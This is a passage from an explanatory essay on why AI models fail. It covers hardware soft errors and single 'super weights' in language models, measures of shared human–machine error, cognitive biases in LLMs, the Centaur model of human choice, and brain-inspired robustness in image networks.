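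The number format also limits the damage, much as a synapse's capacity does in El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's theory. In bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, the same exponent flip turns 0.5 into a number above 10³⁸, as it does in the 32-bit format. Huang and colleagues found that models in this format were the least able to recover. Models that stored numbers as small integers recovered best, because no flip can move an integer outside a fixed range.

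Errors in early layers tended to fade. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total and rescales it, so later layers can dilute an early error. Errors in the last three or four layers have little chance to fade before they affect the output. In one model with 32 layers, accuracy on science questions was 81.3 to 82.2 per cent after faults in the first 29 layers and 80.2 to 80.4 per cent after faults in the last three. The difference is consistent but small. However, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, found that the first layer of one Llama model was by far its most fragile.

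The first word fragment of an answer was also especially vulnerable to faults. In a multiple-choice test, that fragment is usually the answer, and in a longer answer, the model uses it to generate the rest. Faults in later fragments can also matter. Huang and colleagues injected faults at different points in the solution of one mathematics problem. At most points the faults were almost always harmless, but at two points they reduced accuracy by up to 10 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable fragments are those the rest of the reasoning depends on, such as a number used in a later calculation.

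Chai and colleagues injected faults at a lower level, into the individual instructions that a graphics chip carries out while running a model. They tested six small models and counted any crash or change in the output as a disturbance. One fault disturbed 21.7 per cent of runs on average, and eight faults disturbed 85.6 per cent. If each fault had an independent 21.7 per cent chance of causing a disturbance, eight would disturb 85.9 per cent of runs (1 − 0.783⁸). The faults therefore seem to have acted independently, with no sign that the models could absorb a certain number before failing. Many of the disturbances were crashes, which at least alert the operator.

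Silent errors are harder to deal with because they can look like ordinary mistakes. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) corrupted weights at different rates while models solved competition mathematics problems. At low rates, the corrupted answers were mostly fluent but contained faulty reasoning. As the rate rose, models began to mix languages or stop early, and eventually produced gibberish. In programming tasks, the change from faulty logic to gibberish was abrupt.

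When a hardware fault causes one wrong step in a fluent answer, the user cannot tell from the answer alone that it is an error of functioning rather than an error of conclusion. An operator could reload the weights from a clean copy and ask again with random sampling turned off. If the mistake disappears, a hardware fault is the more likely cause.

The studies disagree about which parts and sizes of model are most fragile, partly because they choose the number of faults differently. Chai and colleagues injected a fixed number of faults per run and found that the output layer was the most vulnerable and that larger models were often sturdier. Wen and colleagues corrupted a fixed share of all bits, so larger parts and larger models received more faults. In their tests, the main processing layers failed before the output layer, and some larger models deteriorated sooner than smaller ones. Corrupting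 a fixed share is closer to what happens in memory, where twice as many bits mean about twice as many errors.

### Models that depend on a single weight

The strongest evidence against graceful degradation comes from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. They set just one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70 to 35 per cent, not far above guessing, and it wrote gibberish. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They call a weight with such a large effect a super weight, and found between one and six in each model they listed.

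The super weight is in an early layer, in a step that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. It multiplies an unusually large input, and the model carries the resulting huge value through all its later layers. This value seems to lower the probability of very common words. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81 per cent. When the super weight was removed, the most probable next word was "the", at 9 per cent. Restoring the huge value without the weight recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

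In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average cross-entropy penalty. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The table gives six of their ten models. In the first four, they zeroed weights that Yu and colleagues had identified, and in the last two, they zeroed the largest weights in the same type of layer.

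| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before and after | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 2, listed | 9.59, 42,024 | 73.3%, 60.5% |
| OLMo-1B | 2, listed | 13.09, 47,951 | 60.6%, 27.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6, listed | 9.48, 3,543 | 81.9%, 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1, listed | 8.08, infinite | 80.3%, 25.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2, largest | 9.51, 9.51 | 74.5%, 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2, largest | 12.21, 12.21 | 76.8%, 76.8% |

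OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy because the test only required it to rank four given answers, which a model can sometimes do even when it can no longer write. The important weights also stayed the same across texts. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in activity for all 1,000 passages that Subramanian and colleagues tried.

Subramanian and colleagues found that zeroing the largest weights had no effect in five models. This shows that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, but it does not support their conclusion that super weights are not universal. Yu and colleagues had already found that many weights larger than the super weights are unimportant, and they located super weights by looking for spikes in activity. Subramanian and colleagues did not apply that method to the five models, which may still have super weights among the weights that were not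 zeroed.

A super weight is a single point of failure, and nobody has reported one like it in the human brain. Even the small lesions that disable people destroy a great many cells, whereas these models can fail when a single weight is set to zero. In El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's theory, that is a crash, which is a milder failure than sending an arbitrary signal.

### Why random tests rarely find the fatal fault

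A network can be highly resilient on average and still be capable of total collapse, because very few faults are fatal. A random bit flip in Llama-7B would hit its super weight about once in 7 billion attempts. Researchers who ran a million trials would almost certainly miss it and could truthfully report that the model withstands random damage well.

Less extreme weak points do appear in random tests. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model. In each trial, they randomly flipped 3 in every 10,000 bits in the model's main weights, or about 200,000 bits. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

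Liu and Chen traced some of these collapses each to a single wrong bit. The affected weights all multiplied the same input, which reached about 6 while neighbouring inputs stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in one of these weights therefore had at least 30 times the usual effect. If a single bit caused each collapse, fewer than 200 of the model's roughly 680 million bits could cause one. The true number may be lower, since some collapses may have needed several wrong bits together.

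The effect of a fault also depends on the question. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) tested bit flips in the memory that stores what a model has computed from the text it has read. In a test using short factual questions, all the harm occurred in 11 per cent of the questions. The researchers could identify these without injecting any faults, by sampling 16 answers to each question. Presumably the model was already close to answering them differently.

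All these experiments used models with public weights, and most of the models were small. The results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems, in which outsiders cannot inject faults. But a developer could quickly search its own model for super weights, because Yu and colleagues' method needs only one prompt and no random trials.

### What protection costs

The need for protection depends on where a machine runs. Wen and colleagues give typical error rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ per bit for data-centre memory that corrects its own errors, and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for systems exposed to radiation, such as satellites. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so it would contain on average about 0.1 to 1 wrong bits at the data-centre rates and about 100,000 to 1 million at the higher rates.

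Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits that make it possible to identify which bits are wrong. *SANAI* (2026) describes a way to embed such check bits in a network's weights. Unprotected language models collapsed at every error rate tested, while protected ones kept nearly their normal perplexity with up to 6 per cent of bits wrong, a far higher rate than even a satellite would normally experience.

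Arithmetic errors need a different check. Suppose a chip multiplies the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the weights (5, 6). The correct results, 17 and 39, add up to 56. The chip can also add the rows first, giving (4, 6), and multiply that by the weights, which again gives 56. If a fault changes 39 to 55, the two totals no longer match. Huang and colleagues estimate that applying this checksum to the most sensitive steps, about 31 per cent of the multiplication work, would prevent 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy loss. But if a weight has already changed in memory, both totals use the wrong weight and still match.

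Repeating a calculation has a similar limitation. Huang and colleagues had a model produce the first fragment of its answer twice and start again if the two differed. This caught 82 per cent of the harmful faults and lengthened the wait for the first fragment by only 3.4 per cent. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the model's stored notes on the question, which both attempts used. Many users may share one copy of such notes, for example on a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. A vote among answers based on a corrupted copy would not meet von Neumann's requirement that faults be independent.

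Some protections against faults can lower average accuracy. When Huang and colleagues switched one sensitive step to 8-bit integers, accuracy on science questions rose from 81.8 to 83.0 per cent when a fault occurred, but fell from 85.2 to 84.4 per cent when none did. On these figures, the change improves average accuracy only if a fault affects more than about 39 per cent of answers. It could still make sense in a system where rare collapses are much more harmful than frequent small mistakes, provided it prevents those collapses.

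Liu and Chen try to remove the weak points. They transform the weights before the model runs and apply a matching transformation to each layer's inputs while it runs. Each layer still computes the same function, apart from rounding, but no single input dominates. This brings the network closer to the even spread that the old claim assumed. They observed no collapses in 1,000 random trials on the models tested. The method increased storage by less than 0.6 per cent, the time to read a prompt by 5 to 14 per cent, and the time to produce each fragment by 0.5 to 10 per cent.

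Developers can also train a network to withstand damage. In a method called dropout, the training program switches off randomly chosen units at each step, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one unit. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui find a trade-off between how robust a network is and how easily it learns. Retraining a large language model is also expensive, and Liu and Chen note that it may reduce the accuracy of the undamaged model.

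Further training can also compensate for units that have failed, but an aircraft cannot stop mid-flight to retrain its controller. Brains have an advantage because they keep learning while they work. *Recognizing, managing, and preventing cognitive sequelae after stroke* reports that some patients partly recover, although others stay impaired or decline later. Most deployed language models have fixed weights, so a damaged model stays damaged until somebody notices and reloads it. Reloading restores every weight exactly, which no treatment can do for a brain.

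## Whether AI models make the same mistakes as people

An AI model can match people's scores on a task and still make mistakes that no person would. Watson (2019), in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the likeness between artificial neural networks and human minds is superficial, and calls the networks "brittle, inefficient, and myopic". They are brittle because tiny changes can mislead them. When researchers altered the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for people to notice, a leading image network labelled it a gibbon. They are inefficient because they may need millions of examples to learn a distinction that is obvious to a person. They are myopic because they can recognise the parts of an object while ignoring how the parts fit together. One network did better at classifying a photograph of a face after its mouth and eye were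 rearranged.

If Watson is right, people have no reason to expect either human faults or human virtues from these machines. A radiologist who diagnoses rare tumours correctly can presumably also tell when a scan is upside down, so patients can trust her with cases she hasn't been tested on. Watson warns that people trust accurate machines in the same way, although an accurate machine need not be trustworthy.

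Watson's evidence comes from image networks built before 2020, and some of it is less clear-cut than the panda example. In one experiment, altered images also misled people who had little time to look at them. In another, people could make sense of many images that fool networks.

### Measuring shared error

Counting how often a person and a machine agree is a poor way to compare their mistakes, because two accurate observers agree most of the time by chance. Suppose each classifies 90 per cent of images correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81 per cent of the images and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match on 82 per cent. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore use a measure called error consistency, which corrects for chance:

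κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the person and the machine are right or wrong together on 91 per cent of the images, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, 0 means their mistakes are unrelated, and a negative value means they fail together less often than expected by chance.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that when two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other, working independently the rest of the time, to produce the same agreement. In the example, the machine copies half of the person's results, so both are wrong on the same 5.5 per cent of images, compared with 1 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated.

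The measure has several weaknesses. It records only whether an answer is right, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a machine that calls it a truck count as making the same mistake. It is undefined if neither observer makes any mistakes. It is also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 images, the margin of uncertainty around κ is about 0.2 wide.

Unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can be. When Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks black silhouettes of objects, the people got 75 per cent right on average and the networks 54 per cent. Even if the networks had failed on every silhouette that the people failed on, κ could not have exceeded about 0.56, because the networks would also have failed on many that the people got right.

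### Mistakes in recognising images

Geirhos and colleagues also used images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these to ten people and a range of networks. κ averaged 0.331 between two people, but was 0.066 to 0.080 between people and the three networks for which the paper gives exact figures. It was much higher between networks, at 0.711 for two of those three and 0.793 for the highest pair overall.

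These figures probably overstate the gap between people and networks. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, a 2025 paper that reanalysed the measure, attributes at least part of the gap to differences in accuracy. But Klein and colleagues added margins of error to a later comparison of people with 52 models and found that the gap was probably real. Many of the differences between models were too small to be reliable.

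Newer image models seem to make mistakes more like people's. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models trained on very large collections of web images. It used different images from the 2020 test, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, some current image models appear to share a fair number of mistakes with people while making many others of their own.

### Cognitive biases in language models

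Language models have a more obvious way to pick up human errors, since they learn from what people write and approve of. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 of them for eight biases documented in people. The researchers wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists' help, filled in the specifics of each in 25 ways, and worded every version at five levels of detail. They ran some models at several temperatures and collected about 2.9 million answers.

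In one example question on anchoring, the model is told that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstate highways last year and then asked how many people live in the state. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as biased, because the true figure is over 20 million.

On average, the models gave biased answers between 17.8 and 57.3 per cent of the time. Larger models tended to be less biased. More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases but worsened one, overattribution, which is the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character instead of their circumstances. Rates could also differ widely between biases within one model. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, gave the biased answer in 74 per cent of framing questions, where only the presentation of the facts varies, but in about 1 per cent of questions on confirmation bias.

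Some answers that count as biased aren't mistakes. In another example, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other dress trousers and a shirt. Picking the person in the shirt as the therapist counts as biased, on the grounds that both people are equally likely to be the therapist. But electricians wear overalls much more often than therapists do, so the clothes are evidence. The percentages also don't show how people would have answered these questions, or how the models would have answered without the misleading detail.

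In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models each question with and without the feature that might cause a bias, so that the answers could be compared. They took their judgement questions from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), which provides 30,000 tests for 30 biases. Adding the misleading feature shifted the answers by only 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale.

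Other effects in the *CogBias* tests were much larger. When the models compared two options, the order of presentation changed their choice in 30 to 66 per cent of cases. On opinion questions, they picked the first option 77 to 79 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent expected by chance. Huang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this preference to the way developers train language models. They tested only three models, all from 2024, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

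Their attempts to remove the biases also bear on the premise that abilities and mistakes come together. They recorded a model's internal activity on prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it, then subtracted the difference while the model answered other questions. This reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent. The Llama model lost almost none of its ability on 25 other tests, but the Qwen model lost up to 19 percentage points when the researchers suppressed its judgement biases. So some biases can be separated from a model's abilities, though not always without weakening those abilities.

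### Direct comparisons with people

Comparing a model with a human group can show whether the model's bias is larger than people's or absent in people altogether. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found both patterns. Its first study compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would have better consequences.

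The second study, with 490 people, confirmed the omission bias and found a new one. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while people did not. For example, if an employee asks whether to report a colleague's fraud, a model with this bias tends to advise against it. If the employee asks whether to keep quiet, the model tends to advise against that too, so its advice depends on the wording of the question. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models showed both biases even in more natural dilemmas, where people showed neither.

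The stronger omission bias could have come from human text, but it could also plausibly have come from developers training chatbots to be careful when they give advice. A model that has learned caution may recommend inaction. Finding the same bias in people and in a model therefore doesn't establish that the model got it from people.

*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in the journal NEJM AI in which language models made clinical recommendations. The models were susceptible to cognitive biases, in many cases more strongly than practising doctors. A hospital that used such a model to correct its doctors' biases could therefore make those biases worse.

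It is easier to believe that models inherited a bias from people when the bias is an opinion people openly express. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. A language model has no experience of driving and no obvious reason of its own to hold machines to a stricter standard, so it most likely learned this bias from people.

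### Famous puzzles and disguised ones

Some classic biases seem to be disappearing from newer models. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) repeated well-known psychological tests on recent commercial models and no longer found the errors that earlier studies had reported. They also summarise an earlier study in which many of the wrong answers were not human-like. Models made arithmetic mistakes, or reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong answer.

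There are at least three possible explanations for a vanished bias. The models may reason better, they may have memorised the famous questions and their answers, or developers may have trained them on many questions of the same type. Each explanation makes a different prediction about what happens when researchers change the questions:

| Explanation | Famous question | Same question in disguise | New type of trick question |
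|---|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Right | Right | Right |
| Memorised answers | Right | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| Training on similar questions | Right | Right | Often wrong |

Avena and colleagues tested eight models on probability problems, both with and without having each model write out its reasoning before answering. Average accuracy was 96 per cent on 50 standard textbook exercises but only 59 per cent on 20 problems that tend to mislead people's intuition. The best result on those 20 problems was 84 per cent, by ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking. In a separate comparison, the models solved nearly all of the famous paradoxes but did more than 20 per cent worse on average when the same paradoxes were disguised.

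One of the altered problems is based on the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal an animal and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In the altered version, two of the doors hide sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep that a billionaire has lost. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other two doors, choosing at random if both hide sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep. The possibilities are now:

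- If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, which has a probability of 1/3, the host has to reveal the ordinary one.
- If it hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time, which gives a probability of 1/6.
- If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host can't have revealed it.

Staying therefore wins with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6), or 2/3. Several models nevertheless gave the famous answer and recommended switching.

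This mistake suggests memorisation, but a person who remembered the original puzzle might also answer too quickly. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, the Moses illusion. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller language models often did the same.

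Other mistakes follow more directly from learning to predict text. In 2023 R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where this should not matter. They found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was unlikely. A person who replaces one letter at a time can decode both equally well, though someone who guesses ahead might make a milder version of the same error.

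The results on disguised problems suggest that better reasoning doesn't fully explain why the biases vanished, though it may be part of the explanation. Written reasoning helped much more on the counterintuitive problems than on the standard ones, which is hard to explain if models were only retrieving answers. The drop on disguised problems may understate how much models rely on memory, because some of the stronger models recognised the originals, or overstate it, because disguised problems may be harder to read. There were only 20 counterintuitive problems, so each one changes a model's score by 5 percentage points. Models released since June 2026 may do better.

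Developers seldom publish their training problems, so it is harder to assess whether they have trained models on similar questions. Researchers could test this by inventing a new type of trick question after a model's release. A model trained only on the known types should do well on those and badly on the new one.

Avena and colleagues conclude that language models have inherited flawed ways of reasoning from their training data, but the models they tested were misled much more by each other's mistakes than by imitations of human ones. The researchers added a wrong suggestion to each problem and measured how much accuracy fell relative to its original level. A wrong number that reflected a typical human bias reduced accuracy by 11 per cent, and one with a fallacious argument of the kind people make reduced it by 7 per cent. A wrong answer that another model had produced, along with its reasoning,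 reduced accuracy by 34 per cent. This last drop may have been larger partly because the researchers took each wrong answer from the best-performing model that had failed the problem, which probably made the reasoning more persuasive.

### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur to reproduce human mistakes, which most developers want their models to avoid. The team further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, on records of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur reads an experiment's instructions and everything a participant has done so far, then predicts the participant's next choice.

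Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of its training. It predicted their behaviour better than the original Llama in every experiment, and better than psychologists' specialised models in all but one. Judging by the published scores, Centaur gave the choice a person actually made an average probability of about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama.

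Centaur also reproduced a human weakness. In one experiment, participants predicted the choices of either people or an artificial player in simple economic games. Centaur was right about people 64 per cent of the time but about the artificial player only 35 per cent of the time, which mirrored the results of the original human study. Developers can therefore use further training to deliberately give a model at least some human errors.

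Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose somebody playing a 100-round game chooses option A 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses B for the remaining 45 rounds. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the program played the game itself, starting with A, it would never switch to B.

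In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play a game in which the better of two options changed after 50 rounds. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama, the model Centaur was built from, was worse at predicting people's choices but adapted more normally. They also gave Centaur a card-sorting test in which the player must work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. People sometimes stick to an old rule or abandon a correct one, and Centaur made both mistakes substantially more often.

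Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play on its own, with better results. In a game that tests how people balance trying new options against using familiar ones, it scored 54.1 points on average, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues used the same game and found that, unlike people, Centaur did not adjust its choices to the number of rounds left. Both results could be correct, because the teams looked at different statistics and a player can match the human score without choosing as people do.

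Some critics suspect that Centaur relies on shallow patterns in the records. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur performed best, or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the previous choices, Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions.

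The "J" test is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Participants in the records still made other choices, so a good predictor should have ignored the instruction. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it made some use of the context. The experiment that gave Centaur only the previous choices is more informative, because it shows how much Centaur can predict from people's habits without a description of the task.

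Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, question whether Centaur's training on human choices was necessary. On a standard learning task, they gave other language models a description of the task but no such training. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Da Pelo and colleagues argue that it is a fallacy to infer human-like mechanisms from human-like results. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could probably model almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people.

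Centaur also lacks some of the limits that cause human mistakes. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times very unlike a person's. According to Science (2025), it could recall 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven, and it produced reaction times of one millisecond. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such behaviour to Centaur lacking the most basic constraints on human thinking. Training on millions of recorded choices did not give Centaur the memory limit that makes people forget the end of a long telephone number.

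### Inherited errors and new ones

AI models are most likely to have inherited an error from people when people express it in writing and a machine would have little reason to develop it alone. Popular myths and the blame bias against driverless cars both fit this description. It is less clear that models inherited their stronger omission bias, because training for caution may have contributed to it.

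The tendency to answer "no" looks new, since the people in the same study did not share it. Mistakes that come from how a machine handles its input also look new. Grzankowski and colleagues explain that language models have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because the software may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" before the model processes it, so the model has no direct access to the letters. Misclassifying the panda as a gibbon is another mistake of this kind.

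Some errors made by AI models resemble human ones but may have arisen separately. People who study a list such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to the way language models state plausible falsehoods closely associated with the topic. The models could have picked up such errors from people, but any memory that works by association might produce them. If so, the errors would support the view that intelligent systems err because of the work they do.

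People and a language model can have the same error rate without making the same mistakes. Suppose each falls for 20 out of 100 trick questions. If they fall for the same 20, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 1. If they fall for 20 entirely different questions, they agree on only 60, fewer than the 68 expected by chance, and κ is −0.25. A study that reported only the error rates would make them look equally biased in both cases. Comparing their answers to the same questions one by one would distinguish the two cases.

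Even a high κ would not show where the errors come from, because people and models might find the same questions hard for different reasons. A more direct test would be to train two models on texts that differ only in how often a particular mistake appears, and see whether the model that saw it more often also makes it more often. Abreu and colleagues' invented world of experts with false beliefs shows that researchers can control a small model's training in this way. Running the test on a large commercial model would mean repeating a very expensive training run to learn about one mistake.

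## Whether making networks more brain-like makes them more reliable

Researchers can test whether resemblance to the brain prevents or causes errors by changing how brain-like a network is and counting its mistakes. They have done this mainly with image recognition. Some have built a model of the visual cortex into a network, while others have trained networks to match brain recordings or people's judgements of which things are alike.

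The tests use two kinds of altered image. Corrupted images have ordinary defects such as blur, fog or graininess. Adversarial images, like the panda that a network labelled a gibbon, are made by an attack, software that searches for the small pixel changes that most increase a particular network's error. An attack's strength is usually given as the most it may change any pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The standard defence, adversarial training, does not draw on neuroscience. It attacks the network during training and adds the altered images to the training examples. This takes a lot of computing and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered, or "clean", images.

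### A simulated visual cortex

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues first measured how well 30 image networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of monkeys. V1 is the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Networks that predicted V1 responses better were also more accurate under weak attacks, with a correlation of 0.85.

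The researchers then replaced the first layers of ResNet50, a widely used image network, with a fixed model of V1. It processes an image in three steps:

1. Filters respond to striped patches of particular widths and orientations, in a mixture that follows measurements from monkeys.
2. Half the units imitate V1's "simple cells", which respond only when the stripes are in the right position. The other half imitate "complex cells", which tolerate small shifts.
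3. The model adds random noise to each unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activity, roughly as in real neurons.

Training adjusted only the layers after this front end. Under weak attacks, the new network classified 51.1 per cent of images correctly, compared with 16.4 per cent for an ordinary ResNet50 and 52.3 per cent for one with adversarial training. On clean images, its accuracy was 71.7 per cent, down from 75.6 per cent for the ordinary ResNet50. On corrupted images, accuracy rose from 38.8 to 40.0 per cent, a gain that the paper's published NeurIPS (2020) review called marginal.

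Dapello and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the front end one at a time. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 31 percentage points and raised accuracy on clean images by 2.6. Replacing the monkeys' mixture of filters with an arbitrary one made no clear difference to accuracy under attack and lowered accuracy on corrupted images by about one point. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that the mixture of filters does matter, but in Dapello and colleagues' 2020 results, a close match to V1 contributed little to robustness.

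Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet50 produced less than half of the improvement, so the filters and the noise worked better together. Much of the benefit came from training with noise rather than from noise during the attack. When the researchers switched the noise off after training, the network kept more than half of its gain. Suppose a unit's activity differs by only 0.1 between cats and dogs, but noise makes it fluctuate by 1 during training. Later layers can't learn to rely on that difference, so an attack that shifts the unit by 0.1 achieves little.

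The versions with and without noise predicted the monkeys' V1 responses about equally well, although one was far more robust than the other. How well a network predicts V1 responses therefore doesn't show whether it has the property that makes it robust.

### Stronger attacks

The attacks in the 2020 study changed each pixel by at most one step out of 255. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2022) allowed up to eight steps, a common setting for the small pictures it used. Under these attacks, a network with the V1 front end classified 9.5 per cent of pictures correctly, slightly below the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the ten categories. A network with adversarial training got 31.5 per cent right.

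Su and Kempe then replaced the V1 model with wavelets, a mathematical way to split an image into patterns of different sizes, and added plain random noise. One version got 20.7 per cent right under the same attack. Its accuracy on clean images was about the same as the V1 network's (56 against 59 per cent). This suggests that engineers can do without the measurements from monkeys, but it is not evidence against brain-like filters in general, because wavelets are closely related to V1's striped filters.

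Later work also found a weaker correlation overall. The original correlation of 0.85 meant that likeness to V1 accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in robustness. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 networks on 106 tests of visual skill and of likeness to brains and human behaviour. Average likeness to brains accounted for at most 13 per cent of the variation in robustness. Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, including one that used V1 responses to textures, the kind of data in the 2020 study. Hoak and colleagues had to leave out the networks with the V1 front end because a standard set of strong attacks would not run on them. They suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated those networks' robustness.

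Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, tested whether copying more of the visual system would make networks more reliable. They placed a model of the retina and of the relay station between eye and cortex in front of the V1 front end, which Marques had helped design. They then attacked all three networks at a wider range of strengths. The table gives the share of images each network classified correctly.

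| Largest change to a pixel, in steps | Ordinary ResNet50 | With V1 | With retina, relay and V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 72.9% | 70.4% |
| 0.25 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The brain-like stages helped a great deal against very small changes, but gave almost no protection against changes of four steps, which most people would still hardly notice. For comparison, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list a larger, adversarially trained network of the same family that got 71.0 per cent of clean images right and 42.2 per cent under strong attacks of four steps.

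Piper and colleagues found that adding all the brain-like stages to an ordinary network raised its overall accuracy on corrupted images modestly, from 38.8 to 41.9 per cent. But accuracy on images with simulated weather, such as snow and fog, fell from 36.1 to 30.6 per cent. An ordinary training method that distorts the example images in many ways raised overall accuracy to 52.6 per cent without any brain-like stages. Adding the brain-like stages to that method gained only another 0.6 points on corrupted images, though it more than doubled average accuracy under attack, from 14.3 to 30.7 per cent.

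Piper and colleagues also removed the newer network's V1 stage. Overall robustness barely changed, and accuracy on both clean and corrupted images rose slightly. So a more faithful copy of early vision can be somewhat more robust, but not every part of the copy contributes to that robustness.

### Training on recordings from brains

Training can also use brain activity without building a model of the brain into the network or requiring it to process images as a brain does. In *Using Human Brain Activity to Guide Machine Learning* (2017), Fong, Scheirer and Cox used brain scans of people looking at pictures to decide how much each training mistake should count. If the brain's response to a picture gave clear evidence of its category, the training program penalised the classifier more for getting that picture wrong. For example, an ordinary penalty of 0.5 might become 0.9 for a picture with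 a clear response and stay at 0.5 for one with no scan.
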